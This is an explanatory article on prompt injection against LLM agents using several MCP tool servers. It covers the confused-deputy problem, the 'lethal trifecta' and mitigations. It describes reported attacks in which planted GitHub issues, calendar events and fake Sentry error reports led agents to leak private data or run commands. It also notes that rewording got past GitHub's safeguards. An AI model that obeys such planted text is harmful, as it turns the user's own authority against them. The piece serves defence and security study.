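# Prompt injection and cross-server authority in LLM agent systems

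## How an agent connected to several tool servers acts for its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how the text so far will continue. The attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, and the model follows them. The term dates from 2022. Early attacks made a chatbot drop its assigned task or print its hidden instructions. Developers have since given models tools, and a model that can open files and send messages can do real damage. Strangers write much of what these models read, including emails, web pages and comments on software projects.

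An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents get their tools from several separate programs, called tool servers, such as one for a calendar and another for a code repository. The model's context is all the text it reads when choosing its next step. Because every server's output enters the same context, text from one server can change what the agent does with another server's tools, even if nobody has authorized it to. This influence is cross-server authority.

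The common standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One request, step by step

For example, Ana's laptop runs an assistant connected to two tool servers. The mail server can search her inbox, read messages and send new ones from her address. The file server can list and read the documents on her disk. She asks the assistant to go through her new mail and deal with whatever is routine.

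The application Ana types into is the host. For each tool server, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host holds the conversation, controls the connections, handles the user's consent and combines the text returned by all the clients.

Before any work starts, the host asks each server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the tool's inputs. The host then merges the lists into a single registry for the model, as sample code in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows. The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions. Shen and colleagues point out that these descriptions are free text that the protocol does not validate. A server's operator can therefore add text to the model's context before the model calls any tool.

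Then the loop begins.

1. Ana's request enters the context, next to the host's standing instructions and the tool descriptions.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a piece of text naming a tool and its inputs. Here it names the inbox search, with today's date. Nothing has happened yet.
3. The host intercepts the call, finds the client that serves that tool and forwards the call. It may ask Ana first.
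4. The mail server runs the search with a credential that opens Ana's mailbox.
5. The messages come back, and the host adds them to the same context. The model reads the lot and chooses its next step.

In the sample code, steps 3 to 5 take three lines, which find the client for the tool, call the tool, and add the result to the conversation. Real hosts do more, but they also add tool results to the conversation, so a stranger's email ends up in the same text as Ana's request.

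One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Under this principle, the file server has no access to Ana's inbox, and the mail server has no access to her disk. This protects Ana from a server that tries to collect data it doesn't need, but it also prevents each server from checking whether a request makes sense. A mail server that receives a message to send has no information about where the contents came from or why the agent is sending them. Only the host has the full context, and the MCP documentation expressly leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage that context.

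### Approval prompts and access tokens

At step 3 the host can pause and ask the user for approval. The point at which a person must approve an action before it happens is a consent boundary, and MCP leaves its placement mostly to the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, that the software ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and that it show the user a call's inputs before sending it so that data does not leak unnoticed.

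A pre-release draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's overview appears stricter at first, since it says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their formal, binding sense only when they are in capitals. The page also says that MCP "cannot enforce" these principles at the protocol level. What products do by default is a separate question, which can be measured.

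A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input from the user. The host shows the user the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the July 2026 announcement, the database company Supabase gave the example of a query that would delete data. This kind of prompt depends on the server's developer foreseeing that the operation is risky.

Step 4 needs a credential. For a remote server, this is typically an access token, a string that the client attaches to every request. An authorization server issues the token after the user logs in and consents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer who checks the passport against house rules. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this mechanism optional. Where developers use it, each token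 must be for one particular server, and that server must refuse tokens meant for any other.

Local servers skip these steps and take their credentials from the machine they run on. Ana's file server runs under her account, so it can open any file she can. In both cases the credential ties the request to Ana but doesn't identify which piece of text led the model to make the request.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

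Suppose one of the morning's emails comes from someone Ana has never met. Partway down, it contains instructions for software to find the newest contract among her documents and send it to an outside address.

If Ana had typed a similar instruction herself to get the assistant past a restriction its developers had set, that would be direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly. The agent reads the attacker's instructions in a document or tool result, and its user is the victim.

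Researchers had assumed that the user did the prompting until Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. The chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user was viewing, and they found that instructions on the page steered the model even when a human reader could not see them.

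Greshake and colleagues listed several delivery routes that are still relevant. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which keeps the visible part small. They also listed Ana's predicament as a threat, and thought attacks "could be possible" on personal assistants that read emails, access personal data and send emails.

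### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Mixing commands with content is an old engineering mistake. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) cites the telephone network as a precedent. The network once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could operate the switch by whistling the right tones. A new standard in the 1980s prevented this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

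Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, and a similar fix. An attacker types a fragment of database code into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this history misleads people about language models. A database handles instructions and data as different things, so a fix can enforce the separation, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single sequence. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

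Developers try to supply the missing boundary by wrapping each part of the context in tags that mark it as the user's message, the model's own reasoning, a tool's output and so on, and by training models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these tags affect models internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag had been used. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

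The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, run on an open-weight model. It rated the passages of model reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The ratings therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where it found the most.

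That last result is a correlation, and text that confuses a model about its source may also be more persuasive in other ways. A separate test gives firmer evidence that style matters. Ye and colleagues took planted text that imitated a trusted role and had another model reword it, keeping the argument but dropping the characteristic phrasing. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Models do not obey every instruction they read. In the same paper, ordinary commands planted in a web page worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where they worked in 26%. Because of their training, models tend to discount such text. Unlike with the database's fix, however, an attacker can get past this training by rewording the message until one version works, and can send Ana as many emails as that takes.

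### The confused deputy

An older computer security term for a program in the position of Ana's assistant is "confused deputy." In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy, an operating-system designer, told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics for the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite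 the file, destroying the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. Banning SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and banning only the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later granted the license.

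He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. UT Austin's *25 Confused Deputy*, course slides on a version of the same story, attributes the fault to "too much ambient authority". Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of the account or license it runs under. It applies to every request the program makes, whether or not the request was meant to rely on it.

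Hardy proposed using capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use it to write to that file. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

MCP mostly works the older way. When a server gives the model a label for something it has stored, such as a shopping basket, the guidance for developers is to treat the label as "a name, not a capability" and have the server check the caller's authorization on every call. This check can stop a stranger who guesses a label, but it doesn't protect Ana, because the caller is her own assistant and passes the check.

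Ana's case is also harder than Hardy's because her assistant uses a single person's authority throughout. Hardy's compiler had two authorities, and a programmer could in principle rewrite it to keep them apart. Tymshare did add a system call for switching between them, though two soon proved too few. Ana's assistant mixes up whose wishes it is carrying out, and it makes that judgement inside the model, where the boundary is unreliable. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would have protected the contract, but it would also have stopped the assistant from answering a stranger's reasonable question with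 a file that Ana was happy to share.

### Four questions about the missing contract

The assistant reads the stranger's email and follows the instructions in it. The model proposes a call to the file server, which returns the contract's text to the model's context. The model then proposes a call to the mail server, which sends that text to the outside address. Finally, the assistant gives Ana a summary of her morning's mail.

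The agent used Ana's authority at every step, and no one stole a password or forged a token. The stranger could send a message to her inbox, as anyone can, but had no access to her disk or outgoing mail.

What Ana consented to depends on the host's settings. If the host asked about every call, she saw a request to read a file and a request to send a message, perhaps among a dozen others that morning. If she had told it to stop asking about reads, she saw only the request to send. If it asked nothing, her only consent was the general one she gave when she set up the servers. A good prompt would have shown her the recipient's address and the text of the message, but probably not that the idea came from an email.

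The mail provider has a record of a message sent from Ana's account with a valid credential. The file server may have logged that someone read the contract, or it may keep no log. Only the host could have recorded the calls in order, together with the text that preceded them. Under the MCP guidance, clients should log tool use for audit, but an investigator with only a list of calls would find it hard to tell the theft from a task Ana had requested. David C suggests that a useful log might include the model's full input and output.

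The rules allowed every step. Ana had installed the servers so that the assistant could read her mail, open her documents and send messages for her. If she had asked it to send the contract to her lawyer, it would have opened the same file and sent it with the same tool, only to a different address.

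## A GitHub issue that led an agent to publish private code

The theft of Ana's contract took two tool servers, one for files and one for mail. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, demonstrates a similar theft with one server and one access token, which makes it the simplest form of the problem.

The attack targeted GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public or private projects called repositories. Any GitHub user can file an issue, which is a bug report or a request, on a public repository. To propose a change to the code, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows the new text for the owner to accept or reject. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository as soon as it opens, even if the owner later rejects it.

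GitHub also publishes an official MCP server that lets an agent do all of this for a user. The server works on the user's account, as Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained.

### The attack, call by call

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. They connected GitHub's server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus. Then they planted an issue on the game's repository in which they requested a description of the game's author based on all of the author's repositories, supposedly to give the author more recognition.

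Playing the user, Invariant Labs then asked Claude to look at the game's issues and "address them". The agent's calls fell into three steps.

1. It read the issues, including the planted one. Anyone may read issues in a public repository, and anyone with an account may file one, so the attacker needed no special permission either.
2. It read the private repositories. The token allowed this because it carried the user's own permissions, and users may read their own private files.
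3. It opened a pull request in the public repository containing what it had read. The user's right to change the game's code covered this step.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. None of this was source code, but the same calls could have copied a code file.

As with Ana's assistant, the rules allowed every step. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said, "Everything here is working as designed". GitHub's programmers could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the agent made no call that the server should have refused. An agent that could not make these calls could not answer a bug report, work on private code or propose a fix.

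By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, though Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "always allow". The pull request, like Ana's email, came from the user's own account.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, reported one successful demonstration on one model and gave no attack success rate. It wrote that the problem affects any agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model. That is true of the permissions, but the demonstration did not measure how often models follow instructions in such an issue.

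### Toxic agent flows and the lethal trifecta

Invariant Labs called this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, meaning that an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. The company distinguished it from earlier MCP attacks in which the attacker had tampered with a tool. No tool had been tampered with in this case, so inspecting each one separately would not have revealed a problem.

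Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", offered users a simple test for their own set of tools. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker can write
- a way to send data out

Willison had worried about people connecting several servers that each supplied one of the three. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his first reaction to the demonstration, he observed that GitHub's server supplied all three "in a single package".

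It is hard to list every way an agent can send data out. Even a tool that only loads images from the web can leak data, because the agent can write the data into the image's address. When researchers report such a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks that route. Users who assemble their own tools have no vendor to do this, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

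### Whether two properties out of three are safe

The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker may instead want to delete or alter something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea and covers this case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

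- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. A new session starts with an empty context.

The Pac-Man agent had all three, and removing any one would have kept the salary private. Its user could have removed A by hiding strangers' issues from the agent, B by using a token without access to the private repositories, or C by carefully checking every pull request before letting the agent open it.

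An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, although the diagram that accompanied the rule marked every pair as "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

Suppose the agent has A and C but no private data. It reads strangers' issues and can change a public project, so a planted issue could lead it to add a security hole to code that thousands of people download. Meta wrote that an injection would have "no meaningful impact" in this configuration, but its example was an agent in a test environment. Meta could fairly reply that a popular project is itself a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties. But developers must then work out for themselves what is sensitive before they can apply the rule.

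An agent with A and B cannot send anything itself, but it can mislead its user. It might report that a dangerous bug is harmless, or give the user a link to click that contains private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

An agent with only B and C receives no text from an attacker, but it can still make mistakes that expose private data. In September 2026, the research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations exposed on GitHub. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) attributed the leak to coding agents that had used public workarounds for sharing screenshots. The images included billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Meta lists agents' mistakes among the threats that its rule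 does not address.

An attack can also span two sessions. An agent with A and C could read a stranger's issue and repeat its instructions in a comment posted with the owner's token. A later session with B and C, set to read only what the owner has written, would accept that comment as the owner's.

### One repository, narrower tokens and secret scanning

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model checks each call against the earlier ones and blocks any that names a different repository. This would have kept the agent in the demonstration from accessing the private repositories, however persuasive the issue was. It would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another when the user asks.

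A less obvious weakness of confining an agent to one repository is that public repositories also contain private material. GitHub's documentation for its data labels, on pkg.go.dev, gives draft releases and unpublished security advisories as examples. An unpublished advisory may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and an agent confined to that repository could still copy the advisory into a public pull request.

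The strongest defence against this attack is a narrower token. If the agent's token had covered only the game's repository, GitHub would have refused the request for private files whatever the model tried. But this depends on users choosing a narrow token, and Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, a review of the server for the UK government, warned of "Scope Creep", in which users habitually grant too much access.

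GitHub has since changed how its server handles credentials, but the changes have had little effect on this problem. In September 2025, GitHub introduced a login that issues short-lived credentials in place of long-lived personal tokens. This limits the damage from a stolen token, but Invariant's attacker never had the token. In January 2026, for users with one older type of token, GitHub began hiding tools that the token didn't have permission to use. This doesn't reduce the agent's authority, because calls to those tools would have failed anyway.

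In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the remote version of its server, which it hosts itself. The server checks the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository, and blocks the call if it detects a credential such as a password or an access key. The user can usually override the block. GitHub warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The scanner would have allowed the Pac-Man pull request, because the salary and the plan to move abroad that it revealed are not credentials.

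GitHub now also scans private repositories that have its Advanced Security product. In May 2026, it made tools generally available that let an agent scan code before saving it to a repository. Both kinds of scanning still look only for credentials.

### Filtering what the agent reads

Invariant Labs' conclusion that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server was a little too strong. GitHub's server can identify who wrote each issue and which repositories are private, whereas Ana's mail server could not identify where the text of a message had come from.

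In December 2025, GitHub began to use some of this information in a new lockdown mode, which withholds issues and comments in public repositories if their authors lack push access (the right to change the code directly). With this mode on, the agent would not have read the stranger's planted issue. The same release removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues by default, but this would not have stopped the attack because the planted text was visible.

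Lockdown mode is optional and has a serious drawback. Most people who report bugs in a public project have no push access, so an agent in lockdown mode cannot read or address their reports. For this reason, DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude".

The mode has also had practical problems. In August 2026, a tester for Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried it on someone else's repository. The server refused even an issue whose author probably had push access, apparently because the tester's token could not look up the author's permissions. A more serious flaw affected servers shared by several users. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) reported that such a server checked everyone's requests with the first user's credentials. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* warned that the resulting errors could let outsiders'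 text through to the model.

A newer approach lets the agent read strangers' issues but restricts what it can do afterwards. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article on joint work with GitHub, describes a server that labels each result as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The host keeps a label for the whole context and updates it as results arrive. Once the context holds both untrusted and private material, a policy prevents the agent from posting publicly. Microsoft gives Invariant's attack as an example of what this would stop. An agent that reads only public repositories is not interrupted.

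Of these measures, the labels address the trifecta best, because they block the combination while leaving each part available, and they don't depend on the model's judgement. But users have to switch them on, and the labels have no effect unless the host enforces them. When Microsoft described the work, GitHub's command-line assistant enforced them only as an experiment, and only for some of the server's tools.

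### The same attack on GitHub's own agents

In 2026 GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. In July, Levi's *GitLost* showed that the product could leak private files in much the same way. Levi's team at the security company Noma had set up a workflow to respond to issues. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read it and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

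The researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automatic process assigned it, the agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The researchers bypassed GitHub's safeguards against this by rewording the issue. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) noted that the agent acts on issues without human approval.

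According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner chooses to supply a token that grants access to them. Noma therefore proposed a warning in the documentation. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added one. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable setup but had not issued a security advisory.

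On October 28, GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available for every repository on its site (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Owners can limit a workflow to named repositories and to content from authors they trust. GitHub Next, the company's research group, acknowledged in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that filtering by author "cannot prevent leaks across repos". At the time of that article, the system tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop an agent from publishing it.

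## A calendar event that led an agent to run code on the user's computer

Both attacks on GitHub users copied private text from one part of GitHub to another. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX described an attack that crossed from one tool server to an unrelated one and ran a stranger's program on the user's computer.

The server that ran the program was a Claude Desktop Extension. Anthropic created this format because installing local tool servers was hard and often required users to edit configuration files and set up developer software first. An extension packs a server and everything it needs into one file, so the user only has to click "Install". According to Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions*, the company reviews extensions for quality and security before adding them to a directory inside the app.

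Chrome runs browser add-ons in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach on the computer. Claude Desktop's extensions look much like those add-ons, but they run without a sandbox and with "full system privileges", according to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* gives a narrower description, in which they run "with user permissions" and can access only what the user can. For most people, that still includes every document they own and often their saved credentials.

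### From the calendar to the command line

LayerX gave Claude access to a Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer. The researchers created a calendar event titled "Task Management" with plainly worded instructions to download a project from a public code-hosting site and run its build script, a file of commands that normally turns source code into a working program. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude downloaded the project and ran the script.

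As LayerX pointed out, a human assistant would probably have taken the request to mean sorting out the schedule. Invariant Labs had made a similarly open-ended request when it asked Claude to "address" the issues on the Pac-Man repository. LayerX did not report trying a narrower request, such as asking which afternoons were free, so it is unclear how much the attack depends on the request being vague.

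Neither server was malicious, and both worked as designed. The calendar server returned the event as its author had written it, and Desktop Commander ran a command, which is what people install it for. The attacker could put an event in the calendar, for instance by sending an invitation, but could not run anything on the computer directly. The attack worked because the agent took text from the calendar server, where strangers can write, and passed it to Desktop Commander, which runs commands.

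Running code is also a more dangerous sink than opening a pull request. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent had to carry out each harmful step itself, and the host could have stopped it at any call. Here the agent has to comply only once, by starting the script. The attacker's program can then read files and send them out under the user's account without going through the host, so the host can't ask the user about these actions or record them. A server that runs commands provides two parts of Willison's trifecta, since a command can both read private data and transmit it.

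### Who measured the reach and the severity

LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but did not explain how it arrived at either number. The attack needs one tool that brings in strangers' text and another that runs commands, and LayerX did not count how many of those users had both. It called the attack reliable, but did not name the model or say how many times it had tried the attack.

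The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reported that the flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale for rating security flaws. That score also came from LayerX, whose principal security researcher, Roy Paz, assigned it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero click RCE* noted that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier the industry uses to catalogue vulnerabilities.

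A score of 10 is debatable even under CVSS's own rules. In version 3.0, an attack can score 10 only if it needs no action from the victim. In LayerX's attack, the victim has to ask the agent to deal with the calendar, though they don't have to click on anything malicious.

### The dispute over responsibility

LayerX argued that the host should not let calendar data pass automatically to a tool that runs commands unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but that their makers "don't see themselves responsible" when an attacker exploits that access. He called for AI companies and their customers to agree on how to divide responsibility.

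Anthropic declined to change the product because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. A threat model lists the attacks a developer undertakes to defend against. Anthropic described the MCP support in Claude Desktop as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit.

Anthropic's fullest statement is in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). Spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing controls. She said the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". She advised users to be as careful with tool servers as with other third-party software,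 and added that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were working on prompt injection.

The Decoder, citing LayerX, gave a different reason: Anthropic wanted Claude to combine tools freely, and a fix would have made Claude less useful. Anthropic did not give that reason in its statements to Infosecurity Magazine and CSO Online.

Martinez's point about prompts matters because LayerX stressed that no confirmation prompt appeared but did not mention that the user might have turned prompts off earlier. If she is right, the host did require consent before each command until the user removed that requirement. Someone who chooses "always allow" for Desktop Commander presumably wants Claude to run commands for their own work, but the setting also allows commands that originate in a stranger's calendar event.

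Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. The description "local development tool" doesn't fit well with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic promised to open powerful local servers to everyone, "not just developers", and told users they could install extensions without "vetting code". Being careful about what they install protects users from malicious servers, but neither server here was malicious.

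The outside experts CSO Online interviewed did not agree either. Roy Ben Alta, the head of the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents exist to chain actions together, so the fix is for businesses to control which extensions their staff use, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the lack of a common standard, without which any company could produce only its own patchwork. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such flaws are inevitable with agents and attributed this one to a young company entering an unfamiliar area. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent, but shipped Desktop Extensions without it.

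Paz also told CSO Online that he had tested the rival products Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot. He said they asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. If so, a host can require consent where LayerX wants it. But LayerX sells browser security, and its comparison favours agents that run in a browser. Its head of product strategy, Eyal Arazi, acknowledged that those agents have vulnerabilities of their own, though a hijacked browser doesn't give an attacker the computer's files.

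### What has changed since February 2026

Anthropic now isolates some of the code that its agents run. Claude Cowork, an agent in the desktop app, uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own network rules) to run shell commands and any code that Claude writes. But the local tool servers that come with plugins run directly on the user's device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. A command that Claude passes to one of these servers therefore runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *What to expect with remote execution in Claude Cowork* explains that even an agent running in the cloud can use local servers while the desktop app is open.

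Administrators can turn off local servers and extensions on the devices they manage. Anthropic already let companies block particular extensions when it launched the format. People who use Claude on their own have no administrator to do this for them.

The clearest restrictions apply to a version of Claude Desktop for organizations that get their models through another provider. On June 23, Anthropic (2026) removed that version's option to install extensions from files, without giving a reason in its release notes. According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, extensions are now off by default in that version, and an administrator can set each tool on a managed server to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". If the tool that runs commands had been set to "ask", the user in LayerX's demonstration would have seen a prompt before the download. Users can still add their own local servers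 unless an administrator prevents it.

The MCP standard has changed as well. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a revision that strengthens authorization, but Claude was already authorized to use both servers. None of these changes makes the host treat a command differently when it comes from a calendar event.

### Planted error reports in Sentry

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, described the same kind of crossing in a tool for programmers. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's public code contains a key, called a DSN, that lets a visitor's browser send a report when a page breaks. The key can only submit reports, and Sentry tells developers it is safe to publish.

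The attack begins when someone copies the key and submits a fake error report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker formats the text to look identical to Sentry's own guidance, with a command as the recommended fix. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command in the developer's terminal. The command installs the attacker's code, which can read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

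Here the developer wants the agent to act on what it reads. Fixing an error often requires running a program, which handling a calendar event seldom does. The disguise also matters, because Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by style. The agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Firewalls and monitoring software on the developers' machines missed the attack because every action in it was authorized.

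Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counted 2,388 organizations as exposed because they had published a working key that let outsiders submit false reports to them. The count does not show whether their developers had connected an agent to Sentry, or whether any such agent could run commands without asking.

A smaller figure covers the more than 100 agents that Tenet Security saw act on planted errors in what it called controlled testing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* made clear that these agents ran Tenet's own test code, so neither figure counts break-ins by criminals. Tenet also reported an 85% success rate, but accounts differ on what it was a percentage of. Infosecurity Magazine reported that "over 100" targets were tested, while TechSpective (2026) reported that agents at more than 100 organizations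 acted on the error. All the figures come from Tenet, whose commercial launch SiliconANGLE (2026) reported eight days after the research appeared.

Sentry learned of the attack on June 3. According to Tenet, as reported by Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one specific string, which an attacker could get around by using different text. Pinggy explained that Sentry can't reliably identify malicious error reports because genuine ones often contain snippets of code.

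That defence is sound on detection, but Sentry controls how its server presents a report to an agent, and it could strip the formatting that makes a stranger's text look like Sentry's advice. The agent would still read the command, but the command would no longer appear to come from Sentry. Other products have the same weakness, and Forkast named Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira among them.

### Sandboxes, barred pairs and a prompt at the crossing

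If the local server ran in a sandbox, the agent would still obey the calendar event and run the planted program, but the program could reach only the files and network addresses that the sandbox allowed. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention. But people install tools like Desktop Commander so that an agent can work on their whole computer. The Register's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier* quotes a comment making this objection: "You cannot sandbox something if it is expected to have full system access."

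Most tasks need far less than the whole computer, though. A coding agent usually needs only one project folder and a few websites, and Cowork's virtual machine shows that Anthropic can build such a sandbox. A sandbox would help less against the Sentry attack, because the planted command fetches a package from a public library that developers use every day, and a sandbox for programmers would probably allow the download. Network rules could then keep the package from sending credentials to an unknown address, but the package could still tamper with the project, which the developer might later run outside the sandbox.

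A host could instead bar servers that bring in strangers' text from being used with servers that can run commands. Marking each server once for these two traits is simpler than rating every pair, which would take 2,450 ratings for the 50 extensions in LayerX's count because text can pass in either direction. Because the host can't determine which part of the context prompted a command, the ban would have to cover the whole session. Once the agent had read the calendar, it couldn't run any commands for the rest of that session.

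Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro described a broader rule of this kind to The Decoder. It is close to Meta's Rule of Two but adds long-term storage as a fourth capability. Running commands is not on the list, but a tool that runs commands can provide the capabilities that are, so anyone applying the rule would have to count that tool as several capabilities.

Banning an agent from running code after it reads a calendar event would take away little that users need. Some people may want an event to start a backup script, but they can schedule that without an agent. The same ban for Sentry would leave a debugging agent of little use to the developer, because it couldn't run any code after reading an error report.

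The remaining option is to ask the user when content crosses from one server to the other, which is close to what LayerX proposed. Some evidence suggests that asking works. Pinggy reports that most of the failed attacks in Tenet's tests involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. But LayerX's minimum of asking once would be too weak if the answer applied permanently, because a user who approved a harmless backup would also have approved the attacker's later event.

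A host that always asks would have to check with the user before every command that follows a look at the calendar, and people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading. The host could reduce the number of prompts by asking only about commands that download or install something new. A developer who saw only the planted command, under a heading that looked like Sentry's, might well approve it, so the prompt would also have to explain that anyone on the internet could have written the report.

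## One malicious tool server among several honest ones

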